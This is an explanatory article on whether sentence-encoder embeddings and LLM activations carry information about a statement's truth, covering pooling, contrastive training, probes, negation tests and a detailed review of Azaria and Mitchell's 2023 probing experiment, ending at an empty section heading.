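# Sentence embeddings and LLM activations as evidence of whether a statement is true

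## Statements, sentence encoders, activations and probes

Language models process text as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. To study what information a vector contains about a sentence, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the sentence from the vector alone. The property may be the sentence's length, its sentiment, or its truth. For truth, researchers test whether a probe can correctly label a sentence such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" as true or false, given only a vector made from it.

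The example comes from a collection of statements, which are declarative sentences labeled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built the collection for this purpose in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The vector can come from a sentence encoder or a generative large language model (LLM). A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one vector, called its embedding, and developers usually train it to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors. A generative LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots, writes text piece by piece and computes many vectors, called activations, as it does so.

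People want such a classifier because LLMs often state falsehoods confidently, and a probe running alongside the model could flag a false statement as it appears. The encoder serves as the baseline because its vectors should reflect a statement's meaning but not its truth, as Azaria and Mitchell argued in their preprint, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying* (2023). A higher score from activations would therefore suggest that they carry something besides meaning.

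### From a text to one vector

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text in pieces called tokens. A token is a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so it would probably split a name like "Oranjestad" into several. A transformer looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors. An operation called attention mixes information between tokens, so after a few layers the vector for "city" depends on the words around it as well as on the word itself.

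Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, write the vector for token $i$ after layer $j$ as $h_i^{(j)}$, a list of $d$ numbers. A text of $n$ tokens in a model of $L$ layers therefore yields $n \times L$ vectors, plus the starting ones. A sentence encoder has to reduce these to a single vector, and this step is pooling. Mean pooling averages the vectors of the last layer:

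$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(L)}$$

Last-token pooling keeps only $h_n^{(L)}$, often the vector at an end marker that the software appends to the text. BERT-type encoders also put a marker at the start, and some users take the vector there instead. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared the start marker's vector, the mean of the token vectors, and the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens, and made the mean the default.

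### Contrastive training

Developers mostly compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Contrastive training raises this number for matched texts and lowers it for unmatched ones. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, give a widely used form of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Take a batch of $N$ matched pairs, and let $h_i$ and $h_i^+$ be the embeddings of the two texts in pair $i$. The loss for that pair is

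$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. The numerator measures how close the matched text is. The denominator adds up the same measure over the matched text and the partners of all the other pairs in the batch, which serve as "in-batch negatives". If the matched text accounts for nearly the whole sum, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss close to 0.

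Suppose the batch holds three pairs and $\tau$ is 0.1. The text "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its match, "Oranjestad is an Aruban city", 0.3 with "Llamas eat plants" and 0.1 with "Ice floats on water". The three terms are $e^8 \approx 2981$, $e^3 \approx 20$ and $e^1 \approx 3$. The matched text's term is 99.2% of the total and the loss is about 0.008, leaving little to correct. If "Oranjestad is a city in Cuba", with a similarity of 0.7, replaces the llama sentence, its term is $e^7 \approx 1097$. The matched text's share then drops to 73%, and the loss rises to about 0.31. Training will now change the encoder's weights to move the Cuban sentence away from the Aruban one.

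The false sentence moves away because it is a poor match. If the batch had paired the Cuban sentence with a paraphrase of itself and included the Aruban sentence as a negative, the same formula would have pushed the true sentence away from the false one. The loss uses only a record of which texts belong together, with no labels for truth.

That record can come from several sources. In the unsupervised version of SimCSE, Gao and colleagues paired each sentence with itself. The encoder processes the sentence twice with random parts of the network switched off, which gives two slightly different vectors. In *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022), Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues treated neighbouring passages on the internet as matches. For *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues used an LLM to generate roughly 150 million pairs.

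The supervised version of SimCSE comes closest to using truth. It trains on data in which annotators read a premise and wrote one sentence that must be true if the premise is, and another that must be false. The first sentence becomes the match, and the second is added to the denominator as a "hard negative", an unmatched text that is difficult to tell from the matched one. The label still describes a relation between two sentences, and the premise itself may be true or false.

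### Activations, and why researchers read the last token

A generative LLM learns by predicting each next token across a huge body of text. For this to work, its attention must run in one direction, so that the vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) call this causal attention in *LLM2Vec* and note that it keeps most tokens' vectors from reflecting the whole input. In "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" and "Oranjestad is a city in Cuba", the vectors at "city" are identical in every layer because the texts differ only after that point, so no probe could separate the true sentence from the false one there. Only the last token's vector can depend on the entire statement, which is the reason Bao and colleagues give for reading it.

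Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, located the relevant activations by experiment. They gave an LLM a prompt that ended in a true statement about a city and saved its activations. They then ran the same prompt with a different city, which made the statement false, replaced one activation at a time with its saved counterpart, and measured how far the odds of the next word shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The activations that moved the odds included those at the statement's final word and at the full stop after it. They went on to study the activations at the full stop. Those at the final word sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as all those ending in "China", regardless of whether they were true.

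Researchers must also choose which layer to probe. The LLMs that Azaria and Mitchell used have 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. A statement of eight tokens thus produces 256 vectors, or just over a million numbers, and a probe typically receives only one of those vectors. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token and that layers near the input deal with lower-level features, so they trained separate probes on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. *ReverseEOL* (2026) also attributes a bias towards next-token prediction to last-token vectors in general. Bao and colleagues pick the layer where true and false statements lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. *LUMOS* (2026), which applies the Azaria and Mitchell probe, tries every layer and keeps the one that scores best on data set aside for that choice.

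### Probes and their scores

Training a probe leaves the language model untouched. Researchers run each statement through the model once, store the vector and its label, and fit the classifier to these stored, or "frozen", vectors. The simplest common choice is logistic regression, which computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the frozen vector, the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are learned from the training data, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 values to fit, and its boundary between true and false is flat. Marks and Tegmark also use a simpler probe. They subtract the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones, and score each new statement by how far it lies along the resulting direction.

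Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. With 4,096 inputs, it has about 1.09 million weights and can learn a curved boundary between true and false statements. The choice of classifier can affect comparisons between models. In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) warn that a stronger classifier may help one set of embeddings more than another, and recommend reporting results for at least logistic regression and a small network.

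The test statements also need to differ from the training statements in more than their exact words. If both sets contain sentences about the same cities, a probe can score well by learning which names tend to occur in true sentences. Azaria and Mitchell sorted their statements into six topics, including cities, animals and companies. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, then repeated this for each topic. This is one form of transfer test, in which a probe is tested on statements of a different topic or form from those it was trained on.

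Accuracy is the share of test statements that the probe labels correctly. When half the statements are true, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, which is called "chance". With unbalanced data, a classifier can score higher than this without using the vectors. If 70% of the statements were true, for example, it would reach 70% by always answering "true".

Accuracy also depends on a cut-off, usually 0.5, above which the probe's score counts as "true". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, whatever the proportion of true statements in the data.

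Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely. For example, a probe might give two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, it labels all four as true, so its accuracy is 50%. But both true statements score higher than both false ones, so its AUROC is a perfect 1. An AUROC far below 0.5 is also informative, because it means false statements tend to get higher scores and reversing the probe's answers would give a good classifier.

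### Three families of "embeddings"

Papers use the word "embedding" for the outputs of models trained in quite different ways. BERT, which Azaria and Mitchell compared with the LLMs, is a sentence encoder only in a loose sense, because neither of its training tasks requires a vector that sums up a sentence. For the first task, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in each text, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. For the second, they trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source document. People get a sentence vector by averaging BERT's outputs or by taking the vector at the start marker, which Devlin and colleagues say is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training.

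Sentence-BERT starts with BERT and trains it further to produce sentence embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych took about a million sentence pairs labeled contradiction, entailment or neutral, made an embedding for each sentence, and trained the network to predict the label from the two embeddings and the difference between them. On other data, they trained it to match human ratings of similarity, or to place a sentence nearer to a related sentence than to an unrelated one. SimCSE and many later encoders of this family use the loss with in-batch negatives, which was not part of the original method. All these encoders are trained so that distance between vectors tracks similarity between texts.

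The newer encoders use a generative LLM as their backbone. Neelakantan and colleagues started with the weights of GPT models, applied contrastive training and took the last-layer vector at an end marker as the embedding. Zhang and colleagues did the same with the Qwen3 models. BehnamGhader and colleagues first removed the one-way restriction on attention, then briefly trained the model to fill in masked words so that it could use the words to the right, and finally applied the contrastive step from SimCSE. One of the models they converted is the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which is closely related to an LLM whose activations Azaria and Mitchell probed.

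Commercial encoders now follow this pattern too. The encoder that NVIDIA (2026) released in July is built on the generative model Ministral-3-8B, with two-way attention and mean pooling, while *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) describes mean pooling and a contrastive loss on top of Google's Gemini. The embeddings and activations that researchers probe can therefore come from closely related networks. For example, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Embedding-8B started from the same weights and diverged only when contrastive training began.

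## The case that embeddings encode meaning and not truth

When Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe on BERT embeddings, it did little better than guessing. Many people would have predicted this. They would argue that what a sentence means is different from whether it is true, so sentence encoders trained for similarity of meaning don't encode truth.

### Truth conditions and truth values

Someone who has never heard of Oranjestad can still understand "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They know what would make it true, which philosophers call the sentence's truth condition. Whether it is in fact true or false is its truth value. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) applies the philosopher Donald Davidson's theory of meaning to sentence vectors. On this theory the truth condition gives the meaning, so two sentences are similar in meaning if they are true in the same circumstances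 and false in the same ones. The truth value also depends on the facts. If Aruba ceded Oranjestad to Cuba tomorrow, the sentence would become false, but its meaning would not change.

If the matched texts in contrastive training share a meaning, training moves the encoder towards representing truth conditions, which are what would have to be the case for a statement to be true. Even a vector that captured a truth condition perfectly would not include the truth value, just as a clearly worded question does not include its answer. Judging a statement about a Caribbean city, for example, also requires facts about Caribbean geography. Labeled statements about animals and companies would not supply those facts, so a probe trained on them should score close to chance on statements about cities.

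By Davidson's standard, "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" and "Oranjestad is a city in Cuba" differ sharply in meaning, because no circumstances make both true. A perfect encoder of meaning would therefore keep their embeddings apart. They would be close only if the encoder measured something coarser, such as topic. So the claim that embeddings encode meaning does not imply that a true statement and its false near-copy should have almost the same embedding, though people often say it does.

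Real encoders probably give similar embeddings to statements that differ in an important fact. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) points to the scale that human raters use to score similarity for a standard benchmark. Rescaled to 0–1, it gives 0 to texts on different topics, 0.2 to texts that share only a topic, and 0.6 to texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. The scale does not mention negation. The full argument needs separate support for the claim that changing a fact barely moves an embedding and the claim that, even if the embedding did move, it would not reveal which version is true.

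### How far one changed fact moves an embedding

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) built a benchmark, FOF-Bench, that is relevant to the claim about movement. Each item has an original passage from Wikipedia, a research abstract, a short story or a text for testing logical reasoning, along with two versions written by an LLM. One version keeps the facts and changes the style, and the other is a near-copy with one fact changed. In one item, the near-copy changes a magnesium surface in a physics abstract to a beryllium surface. Adeola held out 8,327 of the 83,263 items for testing.

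Adeola first tested F2LLM-v2-80M, a small encoder built on the Qwen3 design. In 99.58% of the test triplets, it placed the altered near-copy closer to the original than it placed the faithful rewrite. Adeola then trained the model further with a contrastive loss that used the faithful rewrite as the match and the altered near-copy as a hard negative.

| Average over 8,327 test triplets | Before training | After training |
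|---|---|---|
| Cosine of original and faithful rewrite | 0.8269 | 0.9823 |
| Cosine of original and altered near-copy | 0.9919 | 0.9495 |
| Triplets with the faithful rewrite closer | 0.42% | 29.37% |

The extra training moved the margin in the intended direction in 98.5% of triplets, but it put the faithful rewrite first in fewer than a third of them. The average cosine is now higher for the rewrite only because the margins in that minority are large.

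Some of the original gap comes from length, since the rewrites average 574 words and the originals 116. Adeola sorted the triplets by how much longer the rewrite was. The near-copy's cosine was higher by 0.22 on average in the quarter with the most expansion, and still higher by 0.12 in the quarter with the least. Even in that last quarter, many rewrites were around three times as long as the original, so the benchmark doesn't show how an encoder would rank a rewrite of equal length. It also covers only one small encoder, and no human checked the texts for accidental errors.

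FOF-Bench measures whether two texts agree on the facts, not whether either text is true. Adeola did not check whether the original texts were true, and for the short stories there are no facts to check them against. In one story, a sister-in-law loves the game Bubble Witch, and in the altered version she loves Candy Crush. An encoder could rank every triplet correctly by comparing the texts, without any knowledge of the world. Even if it ranked them all wrongly, its embeddings could still contain a weak but detectable signal of whether a text is true. The result is good evidence that cosine similarity depends more on wording than on facts.

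### Negation

Adding "not" to a statement such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" reverses its truth value but barely changes its wording. If a sentence and its negation have nearly the same embedding, then two statements can have opposite truth values and still be embedded almost identically.

Cao tested whether sentence embeddings distinguish a sentence from its negation, using pairs of sentences that human raters had scored for similarity. A software tool negated one sentence of each pair, and Cao compared the original sentence's embedding with those of its negation and its partner. For the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer than a paraphrase that raters had scored 0.96 out of 1, and the ninth gave both the same cosine similarity. Results were better on average. Across eight recent encoders and all the pairs that raters considered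 close paraphrases, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time. Cao concludes that these encoders represent a sentence and its negation as roughly similar in meaning.

In longer sentences one word has even less effect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, another sentence encoder, using a long sentence about university grants. Changing "may" to "may very well" lowered the cosine with the original to 0.96, while negating the sentence lowered it only to 0.98. Word order can matter just as little. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker, 2023) used pairs of sentences that share most of their words. Sentence-BERT gave an average cosine of 0.97 to pairs with the same meaning and 0.96 to pairs with different meanings.

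Search engines offer a more practical test, because many rank documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. *NevIR* (2023) uses two documents that differ only in a negation and two queries, each of which fits one of the documents. A system must rank both queries correctly to get credit, so random ranking scores 25%. No encoder that embeds queries and documents separately scored above 12%. A system that ignores the negation would be expected to score below chance, because it tends to put the same document first for both queries and so gets one of them wrong. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models and found some improvement among encoders of this type. LLMs that read the query and the documents together did better still.

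*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two current encoders on pairs of documents, each an original and a copy in which an LLM had reversed a single claim. In one pair, a child's white blood cell count returns to normal after an infection in the original but often remains elevated in the edited version. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the characters, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58.1% of cases and Jina's encoder did so in 56.3%. BM25, an older method that counts shared words, scored the original higher in 83.9%.

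These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The queries come from the benchmark's general topics, and someone researching a topic might want either document, so scoring the two alike need not be a mistake. BM25 may favor the original only because the edit removed words that also appear in the query. The figures do show that reversing a claim hardly changes Qwen3-Embedding-8B's similarity score, with a median change of 0.01.

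### Why a sum of vectors defeats a linear probe

The tests so far concern distance. A linear probe can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with distance. Suppose the embedding of a city statement is simply a vector for the city plus a vector for the country:

$$v = a(\text{city}) + b(\text{country})$$

An encoder that averaged fixed word vectors would produce embeddings of this form, apart from a scaling factor and a constant for the words that every statement shares. A linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $c$ gives the statement the score

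$$s(\text{city}, \text{country}) = w \cdot a(\text{city}) + w \cdot b(\text{country}) + c$$

and labels it true if the score is above zero. Oranjestad is in Aruba and Havana is in Cuba, and swapping the countries makes two false statements. Both pairs of statements use the same two cities and the same two countries, so their scores have the same total:

$$s(\text{Oranjestad}, \text{Aruba}) + s(\text{Havana}, \text{Cuba}) = s(\text{Oranjestad}, \text{Cuba}) + s(\text{Havana}, \text{Aruba})$$

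For any $w$ and $c$, if the probe labels both true statements correctly, the left side is positive. The right side is then positive too, so at least one false statement scores above zero and the probe mislabels it.

Marks and Tegmark's simpler probe fails completely here, because the average true vector and the average false one are identical. The same happens with any number of cities if each city and each country appears as often in the false statements as in the true ones. Azaria and Mitchell came close to this arrangement when they made each false statement about a city by taking the value from another, randomly chosen row of the same table.

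The derivation holds for any vectors $a$ and $b$, even if the encoder has learned which city belongs to which country. Learned associations therefore do not help a linear probe as long as the embedding remains a plain sum. A nonlinear step, in either the encoder or the probe, has to compare the two parts.

Scaling every vector to length 1, which many encoders do to their output, can be enough to let a linear probe separate true statements from false ones. Suppose that training has made each country's vector the exact opposite of its city's vector, so that $b(\text{Aruba}) = -a(\text{Oranjestad})$ and $b(\text{Cuba}) = -a(\text{Havana})$. Suppose also that the shared words add a vector $k$, and that $k$ and the two city vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. In a true statement the city and country vectors cancel, which leaves $k$. The false statement "Oranjestad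 is a city in Cuba" gives $k + a(\text{Oranjestad}) - a(\text{Havana})$, which has length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Before scaling, both vectors have a component of 1 along $k$, so a probe that uses only that component cannot separate them. After scaling, the component is still 1 for the true statement but about 0.58 for the false one. A linear probe with a cut-off at 0.8 then separates them, and it works equally well for any other city whose vector cancels with its country's.

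Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found a mechanism of this kind in a very small transformer. They used the four-statement argument to prove that no linear probe could separate true from false before the model's normalization step, which rescales each vector. They also proved that a linear probe could do so afterwards, because true statements produced shorter vectors. When they trained a small model with learned embeddings, probes applied before normalization did no better than always giving the more common answer, but probes applied after it succeeded. They found no sign that normalization plays this role in Pythia-6.9B, a full-sized language model, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers.

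A nonlinear probe can itself compare the city and the country. But if the vectors contain no learned associations, it can only memorize the pairs in its training data, which doesn't help with a new city. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was nonlinear, so the additive argument alone cannot explain why it did badly on BERT.

Real encoders are also not purely additive, because attention makes the vector for "Aruba" already depend on the city named earlier in the sentence. The derivation describes the limiting case without this mixing.

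Associations are also a limited guide to truth. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) trained LLMs on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. After training on plain statements of these facts, the models gave the right city a much higher probability than other cities, but they gave it almost the same probability when the prompt ended in "is not". They answered simple questions perfectly but scored 35% to 39% on questions that required combining two of the facts.

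A probe that relied on such associations could correctly label "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" as true, but it would probably also label "Oranjestad is not a city in Aruba" as true. A test made up only of short affirmative statements would not reveal this error.

### Close vectors can still be separable

FOF-Bench and the negation tests show that near-copies have similar embeddings. To conclude that no probe could tell them apart, one has to assume that a small distance cannot carry a usable difference. A simple example shows that it can. Let $m$ be a vector for everything that two statements share, and let $u$ be a direction that differs between true and false ones, with $m$ and $u$ both of length 1 and at right angles. Give the true statement the embedding $m + \varepsilon u$ and the false one $m - \varepsilon u$. Their cosine similarity is

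$$\frac{1 - \varepsilon^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

The cosine equals 0.9919, the average for originals and altered near-copies in FOF-Bench, when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.064. A probe with weights $u$ then gives the true statement a score of 0.064 and the false one a score of −0.064, so it labels both correctly. The small difference does not matter in itself, because the probe can multiply it by an arbitrarily large weight.

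The probe fails if statements vary along $u$ by more than 0.064 for reasons unrelated to truth. It also fails on a new topic if $u$ is different there. In the additive embedding, the step from the false statement to the true one is $b(\text{Aruba}) - b(\text{Cuba})$ for Oranjestad and $b(\text{Cuba}) - b(\text{Aruba})$ for Havana. These steps point in opposite directions, so there is no shared $u$, however far apart the statements are. A probe can therefore succeed on near-identical vectors and fail on distant ones, and the average cosine does not determine whether a probe will work.

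Probes can detect several properties that barely affect cosine similarity. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) reports this for sentiment. In the modern encoders it tests, the average cosine similarity between sentences of the same sentiment is only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between sentences of opposite sentiment, but a linear probe identifies the sentiment with up to 91.3% accuracy.

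Cao found much the same for negation. In a harder test, an encoder must pick the true paraphrase from three sentences that combine negations with antonyms, so guessing gets 33.3%. Cao left the encoders unchanged and gave more weight to the coordinates that helped distinguish paraphrases from negations in up to 1,000 training examples. The average accuracy of eight recent encoders rose from 59.2% to 75.2%, and that of two older ones rose from 33.8%, near chance, to 46.5%. The older encoders already had some of the information, but ordinary cosine similarity did not reveal it.

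Adeola's encoder also did better with a probe than with cosine alone. Before the extra training, a logistic regression on its embeddings of two sentences could tell with 87.5% accuracy whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. This was an easier task than FOF-Bench, because the contradictory pairs already had a lower average cosine than the pairs where one sentence followed from the other (0.30 against 0.52). The extra training on altered facts reduced the probe's accuracy to 70.4%, even though it improved the ranking by cosine.

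Some evidence suggests that negation can shift embeddings in a similar direction across subjects. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines the text encoders of models that match images with captions. Adding "not" to a concept shifted its embedding by about 31% of the embedding's length, and the shifts for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.62. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) finds that some individual coordinates of BERT embeddings differ very consistently between sentences and their negations.

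However, all of these properties are visible in the text. A reader can tell from a review whether it is favorable and can see whether a sentence contains "not", but needs outside knowledge to tell whether Oranjestad is in Aruba. A direction for negation would not serve as a direction for truth either, since "Oranjestad is not a city in Cuba" is both negated and true. Negation also causes difficulties for probes on LLM activations. The results undermine the inference that sentences with close embeddings cannot be separated, but they do not show that embeddings encode truth.

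### Does next-word prediction reward truth?

The remaining support for the argument is that contrastive training does not directly penalize an encoder for ignoring truth. But the same is true of LLM training. Next-word prediction rewards a model for giving a high probability to whatever word comes next, even when that word completes a false sentence. If models learned only what their training loss directly rewards, then probes on LLM activations should fail too.

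Azaria and Mitchell counter that an LLM needs some notion of whether a statement is true in order to predict what comes after it. For example, after stating that the sun orbits the Earth, a text is likely to call this a misconception, whereas after stating that the Earth orbits the sun, it is more likely to move on to the other planets.

Ravfogel and colleagues turned this idea into a model that one can calculate with. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In their artificial data, each text makes two claims, which are both correct with probability $\rho$ and otherwise both random. A model that works out from the first claim which kind of text it is reading can predict the second one better. When there are many possible answers, the average saving approaches

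$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits for each second claim. The saving is 1 bit if half the texts are correct, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even this small reward was enough. With 99% correct texts, their one-layer model memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and at around 7,500 steps a linear probe could suddenly separate true from false.

They also looked for signs of this in full-sized models. Llama-3-8B was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a statement correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing its activations in the direction from false to true tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose from below 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.83 at the end.

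Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. It comes from news articles where annotators marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. But these labels are only a rough substitute for labels of false statements, because an event can be marked as false when the article truthfully reports that it did not happen.

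Azaria and Mitchell's example also has a weakness. "The sun orbits the Earth" is a famous error, and a model could learn that talk of misconceptions follows that particular sentence without representing falsehood in general. Few texts would correct a false statement about an obscure city. A more general reason for caution is that an LLM's final vectors are biased towards the next word. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that a sentence about a merger and one about a surgical operation could get similar vectors if both are about to end in "done". Truth would affect such vectors only where it affects the text that follows.

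Training a model to predict text can also reward only a limited kind of truth. In the artificial data, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with its subject, so an error that most texts repeated would count as true. LLM activations and embeddings both depend on text that people wrote earlier, so neither would change if Aruba ceded Oranjestad tomorrow.

If truth means agreement with what most texts record, similarity training may also reward it a little. Neelakantan and colleagues treated neighboring passages as matches. With this method, passages about Oranjestad will often be matched with ones that mention Aruba, which should strengthen the association between the two places. And if false passages tend to appear next to corrections or further falsehoods, an encoder could match passages more accurately if its vectors reflected whether a passage was reliable. This is the same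 argument as Azaria and Mitchell's reply, applied to matching neighboring passages instead of predicting the next word.

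## The 2023 experiment that set BERT embeddings against LLM activations

The near-chance score for embeddings comes from one baseline in a study of LLMs that Azaria and Mitchell posted in April 2023 and revised that October. They wanted to know whether an LLM's activations can be used to detect that a statement is false, even when the LLM has just written it. They compared the activations with BERT embeddings and with several ways of asking the LLM whether the statement was true.

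### How they made the statements

The test needed sentences that cover separate topics and are clearly true or false without an accompanying passage. Azaria and Mitchell found no such collection, so they built a dataset of 6,084 statements.

Five of the six topics come from tables: a list of cities, Wikipedia's list of inventors, a periodic table, a National Geographic site for children, and the Forbes list of large companies. The researchers used the row for hydrogen to write the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make the false version, they replaced the 1 with the value from another row chosen at random, which was 34. If the other row had the same value, they drew again.

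For the sixth topic, scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. For example, a statement that the sky is "often cloudy" before rain became one that it is "often clear". Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped 48 facts that at least one checker questioned.

Random swaps make some of the false statements absurd. One describes a whale that uses its long snout and digging ability to eat termites. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025), which reproduces the study, cites a zebra that flies. An encoder that captured only which things usually go together might have identified some of these as false, so a model of meaning had some chance of succeeding on the test.

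### The classifier and its rivals

Azaria and Mitchell call their method SAPLMA, short for "Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations". Its probe is the small network described earlier. They trained it for five passes through the training statements and did not tune its settings. For the test on cities, they trained the probe on the 4,626 statements about other topics and then used it to label the 1,458 about cities. They trained each probe three times from different random starting weights and averaged the accuracy.

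The activations came from two Meta LLMs, OPT-6.7b, released in 2022, and the later Llama-2-7b. The BERT baseline was the same kind of classifier, trained on BERT's embedding of each sentence.

The other baselines use OPT's own outputs. When Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT directly whether a statement was true, its answer was correct at most 52% of the time. They then tried few-shot prompting, in which they put three or five labeled statements from the test topic, an advantage the probes did not have, before the statement in question. Because OPT was biased towards "true", they divided its probability for "true" by its probability for "false" and counted a statement as true if this ratio was above average. Finally, they compared the probability OPT gave a statement after "It is true that" with the probability it gave the same statement after "It is false that".

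### Scores by topic

| Accuracy (%) | Statements | BERT | OPT, 3 examples | OPT, "It is true that" | OPT, last layer | OPT, layer 20 | Llama-2, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 52.3 | 78.0 | 81.3 | 92.2 |
| Inventions | 876 | 55.4 | 48.0 | 50.7 | 57.0 | 72.7 | 89.4 |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| Animals | 1,008 | 52.3 | 56.5 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 60.6 | 77.7 |
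| Companies | 1,200 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 81.2 | 86.6 |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 58.4 | 65.0 | 68.2 | 82.5 |
| Average | | 54.3 | 53.7 | 55.9 | 64.5 | 71.0 | 83.0 |

For OPT, activations from layer 20 gave the best results on average, and those from the last layer gave the worst. For Llama-2, layer 16 gave the best results. Using five examples instead of three left OPT's few-shot average at 53.7%.

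BERT trails OPT's best layer by about 17 points on average and Llama-2's best by about 29. Even OPT's worst layer beats BERT by 10 points. These are large gaps for probes of the same design, trained on the same sentences.

The gap between BERT and the LLMs varies by topic and layer. Llama-2 leads BERT by 39 points on cities but only 13 on chemical elements. OPT's last layer leads BERT by less than two points on inventions, and its layer 16 scores 56.45% on chemical elements, the same as BERT. Activations from a 6.7-billion-parameter LLM can therefore also give near-chance results for some layers and topics.

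Azaria and Mitchell suspect that scores differ between topics because the LLMs' training data probably contain much more about cities and companies than about chemical elements and most animals. If so, a probe's score depends on how many of the facts the model has learned, as well as on whether its vectors distinguish true statements from false ones. A low score for BERT could then mean that BERT had not learned the facts.

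The experiment also tested whether the activations merely reflect how probable the LLM finds a sentence. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the false sentence is shorter and more familiar. The probe on OPT's layer 28 scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.62. The probe did worse with rare words, scoring the supposedly true "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" 0.05. These examples are few and hand-picked, but they fit the weak results of the "It is true that" baseline.

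### The shuffled-label check

The classifier has over a million weights and only about 5,000 training statements, so it might memorize them. To test this, Azaria and Mitchell assigned the labels "true" and "false" at random and retrained the classifier on OPT's layer 20. It reached 62.5% accuracy on its own training statements, compared with 86.4% when the labels were real.

The probe did worse with random labels, so it could not have memorized everything in five epochs. Most of the 86.4% must therefore come from patterns that many statements share. The check cannot identify those patterns, because shuffling breaks any link between the labels and either truth or wording. The test on new topics is more informative, and accuracy there falls to 71.0%, so part of what the probe learned did not carry over.

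Azaria and Mitchell give no training accuracy for BERT, so the 54.3% could have more than one explanation. If BERT's probe fitted its training statements well, the embeddings contained patterns that held for five topics but not for the sixth. If it barely fitted them, five epochs may have been too few for those embeddings, or the embeddings may have contained little for the probe to learn.

### Sentences that the LLM wrote

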